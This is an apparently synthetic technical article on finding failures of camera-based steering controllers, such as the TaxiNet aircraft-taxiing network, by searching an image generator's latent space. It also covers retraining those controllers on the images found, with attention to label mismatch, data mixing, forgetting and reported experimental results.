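# Retraining camera-based controllers on failures found in an image generator's latent space

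## Camera-based controllers, image generators and the search-and-retrain loop

A camera-based controller computes steering or motion commands from camera images. In many designs, a neural network turns each image into a few estimates, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a simpler rule turns those estimates into a command. Other designs compute the command directly from the pixels. Both kinds are trained on images their developers collected, and both can steer badly when a shadow, a stray painted line or an unfamiliar time of day changes the image.

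Engineers can use image generators to look for such failures in advance, without putting an aircraft at risk. A generator is a trained model that produces images from a short vector of numbers, sometimes together with a physical state or a text instruction. Engineers search through these vectors for images on which the controller fails, add the images to the training data and retrain the controller. But a generator only imitates a camera, so the controller may fail because of flaws in the generated images that real camera images don't have. Retraining may then fit the controller to the generator without improving it much on real images.

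### The taxiing task

TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing task, is a small example that recurs in this research. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, with a camera on the right wing taking one image per second. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's crosstrack error (its sideways offset from the centreline) and heading error (the angle between its direction and the centreline).

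More than one network is called TaxiNet. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examines a version supplied by Boeing, and *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one with 24 layers. Julian and colleagues trained a much smaller network. Their preprocessing crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and reduces a 200 × 360 colour frame to an 8 × 16 greyscale image, so the network receives 128 numbers.

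A proportional rule, one whose correction grows in step with the estimated error, does the steering. Both *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, and Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use this version:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

Here φ is the steering angle, p̂ the estimated offset and θ̂ the estimated heading error. The minus signs make the controller steer the aircraft back toward the centreline.

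Published descriptions give the heading error in different units. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists it in radians. Chakraborty and colleagues use degrees, and *CS236G_VerifyGAN* (Katz, Corso and Strong), the code for a course project on the same task, labels its training images in metres and degrees. The steering rule must use degrees. At the runway's edge, 10 metres out, the offset term alone is 7.4, which is a sensible steering angle in degrees but more than a full turn in radians. If the steering angle were in degrees but the heading estimate in radians, a 10-degree heading error would change the steering by less than a tenth of a degree, so the heading term would have almost no effect.

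If an aircraft is 4 metres to the positive side of the centreline and pointing straight down the runway, the rule with perfect estimates gives −0.74 × 4 = −2.96 degrees, a turn back toward the centre. If the network instead estimates the offset as −2 metres but gets the heading right, the rule gives −0.74 × (−2) = +1.48 degrees, and the aircraft turns outward. With the 5-metre wheelbase of the usual motion model, its heading changes by about 1.5 degrees in the second before the next image, and it drifts about 6 centimetres farther out.

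### Prediction error and closed-loop failure

Six centimetres is harmless on its own, but each steering command changes what the camera records next, so further errors can carry the aircraft farther off centre. If the next estimate is correct, the rule turns the aircraft back, but if every estimate is 6 metres too low, the aircraft keeps moving outward until its true offset is 6 metres and its estimated offset is zero. It settles there, well off centre but still on the runway. With a constant error of 11 metres, the point where it would settle is beyond the runway's edge.

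Prediction error is the network's error on a single image. A closed-loop failure is a violation of the safety requirement during a run in which the controller's commands determine which images come next. Whether a run counts as a failure depends on the requirement. Chakraborty and colleagues count a failure when the aircraft is 10 metres from the centreline, at the runway edge. Boeing wanted the aircraft within 1.5 metres, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, and *SAVER* uses a limit of 1 metre after 100 metres of taxiing. An aircraft that settles 6 metres from the centreline therefore passes the runway-edge test but fails Boeing's.

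Chakraborty and colleagues compared prediction error with closed-loop failure in X-Plane. They computed the starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within 10 seconds, then marked the states where the prediction error exceeded a threshold. The two sets of states did not match. The aircraft recovered from some states with large prediction errors and left the runway from others with small errors. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch. In one failure, the estimates followed a painted strip at the side of the runway instead of the centreline, and the aircraft steered toward the strip and off the runway. At night, from the same starting state, the strip was too dim to cause this failure.

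Small errors can also add up over successive images. In 400 ordinary simulated runs by Julian and colleagues, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then searched for sequences of small pixel disturbances that would cause a failure. When each pixel could change by up to 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, 26 successive images were enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. At a limit of 0.027, their search found no failure. These experiments did not use an image generator, but they are relevant to searching with one. Ranking single images by prediction error will select some that have no important effect on the aircraft's path and miss some that contribute to a failure.

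### Generators and latent codes

An image generator produces each image from a vector called the image's latent code, and all such vectors form the generator's latent space. Nearby codes usually give similar images, so once a search has found a code whose image makes the controller fail, it can often find more by taking small steps from that code.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses each training image into a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a code drawn at random from that distribution decodes into a plausible image. After training, the decoder alone serves as the generator. Its images tend to be blurry, but the encoder is useful because it can produce a code for a real photograph.

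A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generated images are often sharper than an autoencoder's, but the training doesn't require the generator to reproduce any particular training image. It can therefore omit some of the variety in the real images and still produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

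A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this from training images with added noise. The starting noise serves as the latent code, though it can contain thousands of numbers, and a text prompt often guides the result as well.

Any of these generators can be conditional, meaning it takes another input besides the code. For the runway, that input is the aircraft's state, which consists of its offset and heading error. The state should determine where the centreline appears in the image, and the code should account for any other differences between images with the same state.

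### A generator in place of the camera

In 2021, Katz, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the camera with an image generator in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, not to retrain the controller. Nobody can write down the set of images a camera might record at a given position, so they trained a conditional GAN on X-Plane images and connected its output to the input of the taxiing network. They also trained a smaller generator to copy the GAN's output, because verification tools struggle with large networks.

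The joined network takes four numbers: the true offset, the true heading error and two latent numbers. It returns the two estimates used by the steering rule. The network still computes the image's 128 grey values internally, but the search doesn't have to choose them. The reduction is larger over a whole run, which lasts 16 seconds with one steering update per second in the benchmark as Akinwande and colleagues describe it. Searching over the pixels of all 16 images would mean choosing 2,048 values, while searching through the generator means choosing 34 (two for the starting state and two for each image), or four if the latent numbers stay fixed during the run.

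Katz's group built their proof by dividing the possible states into a 128 × 128 grid and bounding the steering in each cell over every latent code in an allowed range. Finding a failure to train on requires only one starting state and one sequence of codes. Both methods require someone to choose the allowed range. It runs from −0.8 to 0.8 for the taxiing generator, and from −0.01 to 0.01 for the emergency-braking generator that Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) built in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. These numbers have no physical meaning, and Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object that people therefore set the range too wide and include images the real camera would never produce. Akinwande and colleagues instead tie the codes to physical quantities. Their colour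 braking generator has a single latent number, the sun's altitude.

Katz and colleagues measured how much of the camera's real variety a generator covers using recall, the share of real images that the generator can approximate. The usual calculation treats each image as a point in space, with one coordinate per pixel or per feature. Each generated image is the center of a ball that reaches to the k-th nearest generated image, and a real image counts as covered if it falls inside at least one ball. If 9,000 of 10,000 real images are covered, recall is 0.9. Recall depends on how many images the generator supplies and on k, because a larger k makes every ball bigger. The example in the project's code sets k to 30.

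High recall offers only limited reassurance. The "real" images in the project's code are X-Plane renderings of a clean 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the example measures recall on the same 10,000 images that the project collected to train the GAN. It therefore doesn't test whether the generator covers skid marks, puddles or other airports. Recall also doesn't penalise generated images that resemble nothing a camera would record, which is a problem because a failure search may well end up among those images.

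Akinwande and colleagues instead had each generator recreate 1,002 simulator frames from their recorded positions, with the latent numbers set to the middle of their range, and compared the results pixel by pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the small generator from 2021 had a typical error of 0.041, against 0.032 for a newer model of about the same size. The older generator did worse even though its training had included the test frames. In the braking task, which has a more complicated scene, the GANs matched the average brightness but lost much of the structure. Because the latent numbers were fixed, the test covers only one image per position, not the range of images that a search would explore.

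Pixel accuracy may be the wrong target. Geng and colleagues argue that a generator only has to produce images that make the controller respond as it would to real camera images, and they train theirs partly on that criterion. This is a sensible simplification for verifying a fixed controller, but retraining changes the controller, and a generator tuned to the old network may not suit the new one.

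### Five steps, repeated

The loop that turns failures into training data runs as follows.

1. Search. Choose starting states and latent codes, run the generator, the network, the steering rule and the motion model in a circle, and record which runs violate the safety requirement.
2. Select. Decide which images to keep. A failing run may contain only a few images that did the damage, and near-duplicates add little.
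3. Label. Attach the correct answer to each image. With a conditional generator, the state that went in can serve as the label, provided that the image really shows that state. Where it does not, the pair is a label mismatch, and the network trains on a wrong answer.
4. Retrain. Mix the new images with the old training data and continue training. A poor mixture can cause forgetting, a loss of performance on cases the network handled before.
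5. Retest. Run the new controller on the old failures, search again for fresh ones, and test it on held-out conditions, meaning conditions absent from the training data.

A repair round is one pass through these steps. Chakraborty and colleagues ran one round using images from the flight simulator instead of a generator, and the set of unsafe starting states shrank by a fifth.

A simple search can be enough to find failures. On their braking task, Akinwande and colleagues found most failing runs by drawing starting states and latent codes uniformly at random. A retraining study therefore needs a random-latent control, a second network retrained on equally many images from randomly drawn codes. Without it, an improvement might come from the extra images alone and be wrongly attributed to the search.

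Cai and colleagues note that a controller that is safe with the generator may not be safe in the real world. Similarly, a repair may not hold outside the generator, because the network may have only adapted to generator artifacts that no real camera would record. The loop may converge, with fewer failures left to find after each round, or each repair may create new ones. The retrained controller also may not do better on real photographs and physical machines under conditions that its training left out.

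## Turning a failing latent code into training data

Suppose a search on the taxiing task has found a starting state and a sequence of latent codes that take the aircraft off the runway. Retraining the network on this failure requires images, each labeled with the offset and heading error the network should have estimated, and a weight for those images relative to the thousands the network already handles. A mistake in any of these can spoil the repair, and the labels are the easiest to get wrong.

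### Where the label comes from

The easiest way to label the new image is to reuse the label of the image it came from. Agarwal and Chinchali, in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022), start from an image whose correct label they know and change its latent code until the new image makes the controller perform badly. On the taxiing task, they give the new image the original label. Fog or darkness doesn't move the aircraft, so the correct label stays the same. This holds only if nothing else in the image changed. Their generator is a variational autoencoder that builds the whole scene from one code, with no separate input for the aircraft's position, so a change to the code that dims the centreline may also shift it.

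Sometimes the old label is clearly wrong. In Agarwal and Chinchali's two obstacle-avoidance tasks, the search moves obstacles into the robot's path, so the old route would cause a collision. They compute a new route with a conventional path planner. The planner needs obstacle positions, and if someone has to recover these from a generated image, any mistake ends up in the new label. A person could label the images instead, which is slow but workable for drawing boxes around cars. It is nearly impossible for an 8 × 16 greyscale runway image whose label is an offset in metres.

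With a state-conditioned generator, such as the one Katz and colleagues built for the runway, the input state serves as each image's label, so any number of images can be labeled without extra work. A label is correct only if the image shows that state.

An ordinary renderer gives a firmer guarantee that an image matches its label. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) makes road images by pasting pictures of cars onto road backgrounds. The program computes each car's position and size from the same numbers that define its label, and it checks that every car is visible. A trained generator has no such built-in geometry and relies on the link between state and image that it learned in training.

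### How a generator can draw the wrong state

The link between a generated image and its requested state can be weak. In the GAN training that Katz and colleagues describe, the discriminator receives real images with their true states and generated images with the requested ones. It never receives a real image with the wrong state, so it can do fairly well by checking whether the image looks like a runway and making little use of the state.

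*On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2024) tests for this weakness on 500 street scenes by swapping each image's condition for one from a different image. The results suggest that the discriminator pushed the generator toward plausible street images in general, rather than images that matched the condition. A day-to-night generator in the same work captured the overall look of night but added objects that were not in the daytime scene. Cars can also vanish from generated weather images. Either change can make an image's label wrong. A sensible precaution is to also train the discriminator on deliberately mismatched pairs, marked as wrong.

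The runway generator does better than this on average. When Katz and colleagues ran the taxiing network on generated images, its estimates scattered around the requested state about as much as on simulator images. The worst match they found was near the edge of the range of states, where the line at the side of the runway appeared at a slightly wrong angle. The aircraft is also closest to failing there, since the training offsets stopped at 11 metres and the runway ends at 10. *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* (2021) reports a similar weakness with pictures of chairs, which usually came out worse at viewing angles outside the training range.

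Rare states can lead to label errors even inside the range the training data covers. In *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a generator on real driving images labelled with steering angles. Few images share any exact angle, so for each requested angle their procedure also uses images with nearby angles, widening the neighbourhood until it has enough of them. This is a reasonable way to train on scarce data, but it builds a small label mismatch into the generator wherever examples are sparse, which probably includes sharp turns.

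The latent code can also weaken the link between state and image. Geng and colleagues compared a conditional GAN that has two latent numbers with a generator that has none and produces exactly one image per state. On their braking task, replacing the simulator's camera with the GAN changed the brake command by an average of 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.025 for the other generator. The two models were also trained differently, so the latent numbers may not explain the whole gap. Removing the latent numbers also limits the search for failures to the state, so shadows, fog and worn paint can no longer vary while the aircraft stays in the same place.

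### What a wrong label does to the network

Suppose the requested state is an offset of 4 metres, but the generated image shows the runway as it looks from 3 metres. The network estimates 3, which is correct for the image. The squared-error loss used in training is (3 − 4)² = 1 when it should be 0. Its slope with respect to the estimate is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, so gradient descent raises the estimate away from the correct value of 3.

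The training data probably also contains correctly labelled images that look like this one. Let m be the share of look-alikes that carry the wrong label. The network can't tell them apart, so it does best with a single estimate p̂ that minimises

(1 − m)(p̂ − 3)² + m(p̂ − 4)²

The minimum is at p̂ = 3 + m, so if a quarter of the look-alikes are mislabelled (m = 0.25), the network learns to predict 3.25 metres when the aircraft is at 3. With the heading error at zero, the steering command becomes −2.41 degrees instead of −2.22, a small overcorrection that the network didn't make before the repair.

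The retrained network would also seem to perform better when tested in the generator, because a requested offset of 4 metres still produces the 3-metre picture, and the network's higher estimate makes the simulated aircraft turn back more firmly.

With randomly drawn codes, mismatches in opposite directions would partly cancel out. A failure search loses this cancellation because it selects images on which the estimate and the state disagree in a harmful way. An image that shows the wrong offset fits that description even when the network is perfect. The share of mislabelled images among the failures can therefore be much higher than the generator's average accuracy suggests.

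A second network can catch some of these cases. The chair study trains one to recognise the viewing angle in a picture, then applies it to generated images whose requested angle is known. The label score is usually the average gap between the requested and recognised values. On the steering images, Ding and colleagues report scores of 3.95 and 5.50 for two ways of guiding their own generator, and 19.9 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a general image model that takes its condition as text. By the usual convention, these scores are in degrees. They include the recognising network's mistakes as well as the generator's, but a text prompt is clearly a poor way to request a precise angle.

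The same check can filter a failure set image by image. With a tolerance of half a metre, it would discard the 4-metre image that looks like 3 metres. But the checking network may fail on the same foggy image as the controller, and the filter would then discard the failures worth keeping. The checking network should therefore be trained on different data from the controller, and someone should review a sample of the images it rejects.

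### Choosing which images to keep

Chakraborty and colleagues count every image that the aircraft records after an unsafe start as a failure input. This makes sense for training a warning system, which they also do, but it is crude for retraining because the set includes images on which the network's estimate was fine.

A better test is to correct the network's estimates and rerun the failure. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes this test for whole runs. Every failing run it rechecked met the requirement once the true offset and heading replaced the estimates, so the network's errors caused each failure. Engineers could instead correct the estimates for one image at a time and keep the images whose correction prevents the failure. Because small errors add up, they may have to correct short stretches of the run rather than single images.

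Some images in a failing run come too late for a correct estimate to prevent the failure. Suppose the aircraft is 9.5 metres from the centreline and pointing 20 degrees away from it. At 5 metres per second, it moves another 5 × sin 20° = 1.7 metres outward before a new steering command can affect its position, so it leaves the runway whatever the network estimates. The image may still be a valid training example, but preventing this failure requires correcting the network's estimates on earlier images.

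Small steps from one failing code can produce hundreds of near-copies. Dreossi and colleagues filter these out by requiring a distance of at least 0.5 between any two failures. They describe each road image with fourteen numbers. The distance between two images is one point for each difference in background or car model, plus the straight-line distance between the remaining values, such as car positions and brightness. Two images with the same road and cars in slightly different positions, at a distance of 0.48, would count as copies.

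In their experiment, the rule made little difference to the detector's accuracy. They added 750 failures to 1,500 original images, retrained an object detector and tested it on several sets of new failures. The share of its detections that were correct rose by 15.0 percentage points with the rule and 14.4 without it, while the share of cars it found rose by 14.3 and 14.6 points. Random sampling had probably already spread the images out well enough. The rule also increased the time needed to find each failure from 30 seconds to 55.

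Spacing should matter more when the search homes in on failures. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) note in *VERIFAI* that searches guided by earlier results efficiently produce similar failures, whereas unguided sampling is better suited to producing diverse ones. On the taxiing task, one guided search ended up placing about 79% of its samples in a single 200-metre stretch of runway. In the object-detection experiment, retraining on failures from the same kind of search raised the share of correct detections by 16.1 points, but it raised the share of cars found by only 6.2 points, less than half the gain from random sampling.

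Dreossi and Ghosh's group also looked for patterns among the failures, such as recurring car models and backgrounds, and generated new images to match. With 250 of these images, the detector did almost as well as with 750 randomly sampled failures, so variety and relevance can apparently make up for having far fewer images.

The distance measure for a latent-space search needs care because metres of offset, degrees of heading and units of latent code have no common scale. Two distant codes can also decode into almost the same image, so it is safer to compare the images as well as the codes.

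Distance in latent space can also be used to keep the search away from implausible images. Agarwal and Chinchali penalise each new code by its distance from the original, so a large move has to make the controller perform much worse to outweigh the penalty. A short move is also less likely to shift the centreline, which makes keeping the old label safer. Katz and colleagues used a simpler limit for the taxiing generator. They cut its latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because codes near the edge often produced artifacts, and they lost little variety. Both methods make bad images less likely but don't rule them out, and a strict limit may also exclude real but unusual conditions.

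### Fine-tuning or starting again

After choosing and labelling the images, engineers can either continue training the existing network from its current weights (fine-tuning) or train a new one from random weights on the combined data.

Fine-tuning is faster than training from scratch, and a short run keeps the network close to the old one. But the result depends on when training stops, and a long run on a small set of failures can change the network a lot. Training from scratch takes more compute but treats old and new images alike from the first step. However, two networks with different random starting weights will differ somewhat even when trained on identical data, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the new images' effect. Agarwal and Chinchali repeat their runs with five random seeds, and Dreossi and colleagues average over five experiments.

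### The mixed loss and forgetting

Either way, the training has to balance two aims. The mixed loss is

L = (1 − a) × L_original + a × L_failure

where L_original is the average loss on the original data, L_failure is the average loss on the added failures, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the failures have no influence. At a = 1 the network trains on nothing else.

If engineers simply pool the images, the relative sizes of the two sets determine a. With 10,000 original images and 500 failures, ordinary training gives a = 500/10,500, or about 0.05. To raise it to 0.2, engineers can multiply the two losses by different weights or fill a fifth of every training batch with failures. In batches of 100, one pass through the original images then takes 125 batches and 2,500 failure images, so each of the 500 failures appears five times. This repetition, called upsampling, increases the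 failures' influence without adding information, and too much of it may lead the network to memorise those pictures.

A toy network with a single weight w shows why a large share of failures in the training data causes forgetting. Let its loss be w² on the original data and (w − 1)² on the failures. Before the repair, w is 0, so the original loss is 0 and the failure loss is 1. If failures make up a share a of the training data, the mixed loss is lowest at w = a. At a = 0.2, the failure loss falls to 0.64 and the original loss rises to only 0.04. At a = 0.8, the failure loss falls to 0.04, but the original loss rises to 0.64. The original loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so the first part of the repair raises it only slightly, and each further step raises it more.

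A real network has far more weights and may be able to fit both sets. Dreossi and colleagues varied the number of added failures and saw no forgetting. The table gives their first round, with their ratios of added to original images converted to values of a. Each cell shows the share of detections that were correct, then the share of cars found.

| Mixing share a | Original test set | New failures |
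|---|---|---|
| 0 (before retraining) | 98.5%, 98.4% | 69.6%, 79.8% |
| 0.07 | 98.4%, 98.6% | 76.3%, 87.1% |
| 0.15 | 98.8%, 99.1% | 82.0%, 92.2% |
| 0.26 | 98.4%, 99.1% | 82.3%, 91.1% |
| 0.33 | 98.7%, 99.1% | 80.0%, 91.5% |

Most of the benefit was achieved by a = 0.15, and adding more failures gave no clear further improvement. This was a favourable case, though, because one renderer produced all the images and all the labels were exact. Conflict is more likely when failures are mislabelled or come from one narrow condition. On the taxiing task, for instance, further training with extra images of a runway intersection made the aircraft's overall performance worse.

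The original-data term protects performance only on the kinds of images the original data contains. If a network could already handle wet runways that its training set never included, nothing in the mixed loss preserves that ability. An average can also hide worse performance in some conditions, such as when estimates improve slightly at noon but get much worse at dusk. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore require a refined controller to keep the performance it was designed for, and warn that refinement may introduce new kinds of failure.

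Some repair methods deal with forgetting more directly. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) requires that starting states the controller already handles stay safe after the repair, and seeks a formal proof that they do. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) keeps the original controller and adds patches that act only in small regions of its input space. An unsafe controller may need many such patches, and the method doesn't yet scale well to systems with many state variables. For a network that takes in camera images, retraining on mixed data remains more practical, with forgetting measured afterwards.

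A retraining study should report at least the number of added images, the source of their labels, the mixing share, and performance on the original test set before and after retraining. The mixing share matters because 500 added failures could be a share of 0.05 or 0.5, and the original test set matters because a controller could improve on the failures but get worse on other images. For the last row of the table, these details are 750 added images, labels from the renderer, and a mixing share of 0.33. On the original test set, the percentage of detections that were correct rose from 98.5% to 98.7%, and the percentage of cars found rose from 98.4% to 99.1%.

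## What happened when networks were retrained on searched latent codes

Agarwal and Chinchali ran the most direct early test of this kind of repair. In all three of their tasks, networks retrained on images found in an autoencoder's latent space did better under shifted conditions than networks trained with ordinary image augmentation. It is less clear how much of that improvement came from the search. Their best-known result, on taxiing at night, has the further problem that the autoencoder had already trained on night images.

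### From control cost back to the latent code

A perception network first compresses the camera image into a short vector. A planning network combines that vector with the robot's recent positions and predicts waypoints, the next positions the robot should pass through. A model-predictive controller then uses a simple motion model to find the commands that minimise

J = Σ (wₜ − xₜ)ᵀ Q (wₜ − xₜ) + Σ uₜᵀ R uₜ

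Here wₜ is the predicted waypoint at step t, xₜ the planned state and uₜ the command. The matrices Q and R set the penalties for deviating from the waypoints and for using large commands. The control cost J is the minimum value of the objective.

Every stage between the latent code and the cost J is differentiable, including the optimisation, so backpropagation gives the gradient of J with respect to the latent code. This gradient points in the direction in latent space that raises J fastest. The autoencoder's decoder stays frozen, so the search is limited to images the decoder can already produce.

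For an original code v and a new code v̄, the search minimises

L = −J(v̄) + κ‖v̄ − v‖²

Minimising −J raises the control cost, and κ sets the weight of the distance penalty. Suppose the code v̄ is a single number starting at 0, and the cost rises by 60 for each unit moved. With κ = 30, the loss is −60v̄ + 30v̄², which is lowest at v̄ = 1. With κ = 300, the loss is lowest at v̄ = 0.1, so the image changes much less. Agarwal and Chinchali tried values from 0.3 to 300 on 500 planning scenes, and higher values produced milder scenes. They chose 30 for the planning task and 100 for the other two.

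J is an imperfect measure of the network's mistakes. It compares the planned motion with the waypoints the network predicts, whether or not those are correct. If an aircraft is 6 metres off the centreline and the network places it on the centreline, following that estimate takes little effort and J stays low. In the obstacle tasks, J can also rise because the scene has become harder. In one robot-arm example, J rose from 112 to 5,568 when the search moved two boxes into the arm's path, but the arm would have had to swerve around them even with a perfect network.

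The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a training image and its latent code, and create a matrix with random entries.
2. Multiply the current code by the matrix and decode the result into an image.
3. Run the perception and planning networks and the controller on that image, and record J.
4. Compute L and adjust the matrix by one gradient step.
5. Keep the image if its J is at least as high as the best so far.
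6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times (10 for planning, 5 for the arm and 15 for taxiing), then add the last image kept, with its label, to the new dataset.
7. After doing this for many training images, retrain the perception and planning networks on the original and new images together.

Step 5 chooses which image to keep by comparing only control cost. The distance penalty influences where the search goes, but if an early step lands far from the original code and produces a very high control cost, the algorithm still keeps that image. This makes it harder to justify reusing the original label on the taxiing task.

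### Three tasks and five training schemes

In the planning task, a robot must cross a flat workspace without hitting elliptical obstacles, using a 100 × 100 greyscale image. The original training set has 7,000 scenes, and the search adds 10,000. In the second task, a simulated robot arm reaches for a blue ball while avoiding red boxes. Its original training set has 20,000 scenes, and the search again adds 10,000. For both tasks, the shifted test set contains larger obstacles, placed closer together.

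The taxiing task uses 128 × 128 colour images from X-Plane, much larger than the 8 × 16 images in the verification work. The simulator dataset has 44,000 training images and 11,000 test images for each of four conditions: afternoon, morning, overcast and night. The network trains on afternoon images, and the shifted test set consists of night images.

Agarwal and Chinchali compared five training schemes. The first used only the original data, and the second added more images from the same or a very similar distribution (morning images, for the taxiing task). The third added randomly altered copies of the original images. The fourth was CURL, an existing method that trains a network to extract similar features from differently altered copies of one image. The fifth added the images found by the latent-space search. They ran each scheme with five random seeds.

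The table gives the improvement from searched images over ordinary augmentation. Waypoint error is the squared difference between the predicted and correct waypoints.

| Task | Test set | Control cost | Waypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Larger obstacles | 33.6% | 66.1% |
| Planning | Searched images | 49.9% | 51.5% |
| Robot arm | Larger obstacles | 29.1% | 37.1% |
| Robot arm | Searched images | 36.2% | 32.8% |
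| Taxiing | Night | 36.2% | 89.2% |
| Taxiing | Searched images | 41.7% | 69.1% |

The lower waypoint errors are more convincing evidence than the lower J, because a network could lower J by predicting waypoints that are easy to follow but wrong. The drop in waypoint error largely rules that out.

The searched test sets favour the retrained network. Agarwal and Chinchali made these sets by running the same algorithm and decoder on held-out original images. The algorithm searches against the original networks, so the resulting images test whether retraining fixed the original controller's weaknesses. A new search against the retrained controller might have found other weaknesses.

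On the original test sets, the retrained network performed as well as the one trained only on original data and slightly worse than those trained with the other three schemes. The collision counts for the planning task, each out of 2,200 test scenes, show the size of these differences.

| Training data | Original obstacles | Larger obstacles | Searched obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
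| More of the same | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| Searched images | 334 | 422 | 623 |

Searched images made up 59% of the combined training data, and the network still had fewer collisions on the original test set than before retraining. On the larger obstacles, it collided in 19% of scenes, compared with 22% for ordinary augmentation, which is a useful gain but leaves the controller far from fixed.

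Agarwal and Chinchali describe the drop from 489 collisions to 422 as an improvement of 15.8%, which is the difference divided by the smaller number. A reduction is usually calculated by dividing by the starting number, which gives 13.7%. If they also divided by the smaller number when calculating the cost improvements, the 36.2% improvement at night is a cost reduction of about 27%, and the 89.2% improvement in waypoint error is a reduction of about 47%.

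### What the night test measured

In the taxiing experiment, the search decodes one image, obtains one prediction and calculates the cost of one plan. The test uses stored images, so the aircraft's steering never affects what the camera records next. The night result is therefore a lower planned cost and a lower prediction error on separate images, and the experiment didn't measure how often the aircraft would fail in closed loop. This matters less in the planning task, where a single image shows all the obstacles and is enough to determine whether the robot's path hits one.

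Agarwal and Chinchali call the night images "real", meaning that they come directly from X-Plane and not from the autoencoder, though no physical camera recorded them.

The bigger problem is that the autoencoder trained on night images. Agarwal and Chinchali disclose this and defend it by imagining a renderer that can produce any scene from continuous parameters. They argue that nobody could train a controller on every such scene, so a search is needed to find the useful ones, and it can only find scenes the renderer can draw. They had no such renderer for the runway, so they trained the autoencoder on night images as a substitute. They stress that the controller's networks had never received a night image before the search.

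This is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim. The experiment suggests that a search can find night scenes in a generator that already represents them, and that the controller benefits from retraining on them. It doesn't show that the search can prepare a controller for conditions nobody has collected images of. The developers also had 44,000 night training images with known aircraft positions, and could have trained the controller on them directly. Comparing the two methods would have shown how close the search comes to matching direct training.

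The method would be more useful to a team with many unlabelled night photographs. An autoencoder needs no labels, so the team could train it on those photographs, start each search from a labelled afternoon image and reuse that label for the night image the search produces. This would give the team labelled night images for training, provided the change from afternoon to night didn't also shift the centreline.

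Agarwal and Chinchali also leave unclear how they trained the perception network. It is the encoder half of an autoencoder, and the autoencoder used for rendering had been trained on night images. The statement that perception had never received a night image can be true only if they trained a separate encoder on afternoon images or reset the encoder first. They say that they retrained the encoder after the search, but not what weights it started from.

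The augmentation baseline may have been weak too. The general method description lists random contrast, brightness and blur, but the details for the taxiing task list random crops, rotations and hue changes. Changing the hue of an afternoon image doesn't make it look much like night. Cropping or rotating a runway image can change the apparent offset or heading, which makes the label wrong if it isn't updated. Brightness and contrast changes would have made a fairer baseline.

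None of the five schemes is a random-latent control. This matters especially at night, because a quarter of the images available for the autoencoder showed night, so random changes to the latent code might also have darkened many afternoon images. A simple control would have moved each labelled code as far as the search did, but in a random direction.

### A search compared with random latent changes

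A year earlier, *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) had included a similar control. In its main camera-based task, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. A camera on the pendulum faces a picture, such as a handwritten digit, and the controller infers the pendulum's position from how the picture appears. An autoencoder generates new pictures, and a simulator computes the camera's view as the pendulum swings, so the controller's commands determine what it receives next.

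The controller learns by reinforcement learning, from rewards for keeping the pendulum upright, so the new pictures need no labels. But the simulator isn't differentiable, so the search can't follow the gradient of the true cost. Ren and Majumdar instead train a small network to predict the cost from the latent code, and follow its gradient:

z ← z₀ + η∇[C̃(z) − λd(z, z₀)]

C̃ is the predicted cost, d the distance from the original code z₀, λ the weight of the distance penalty and η the step size. The search continues until the predicted cost has risen by 20% of its range over all the pictures. They also limit how steeply C̃ can change across latent space, so pictures with very different costs must lie far apart. In each of 30 rounds, they add the pictures found by the search to the training set, retrain the controller, and then update the autoencoder and the cost predictor.

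The random-latent control had no cost predictor and moved the codes at random by roughly the same amount. Another version kept the search but removed the limit on steepness. Each controller trained on 200 pictures of one digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, plus the generated pictures. The test pictures came from USPS, a separate collection with more cursive handwriting. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds, on a scale where 0 means a pendulum hanging still and 1 matches a controller with access to the pendulum's true state.

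| Digit | No added pictures | Random latent changes | Search without the limit | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.519 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.771 | 0.787 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.611 | 0.579 | 0.626 |
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.522 | 0.541 | 0.589 |
| 6 | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
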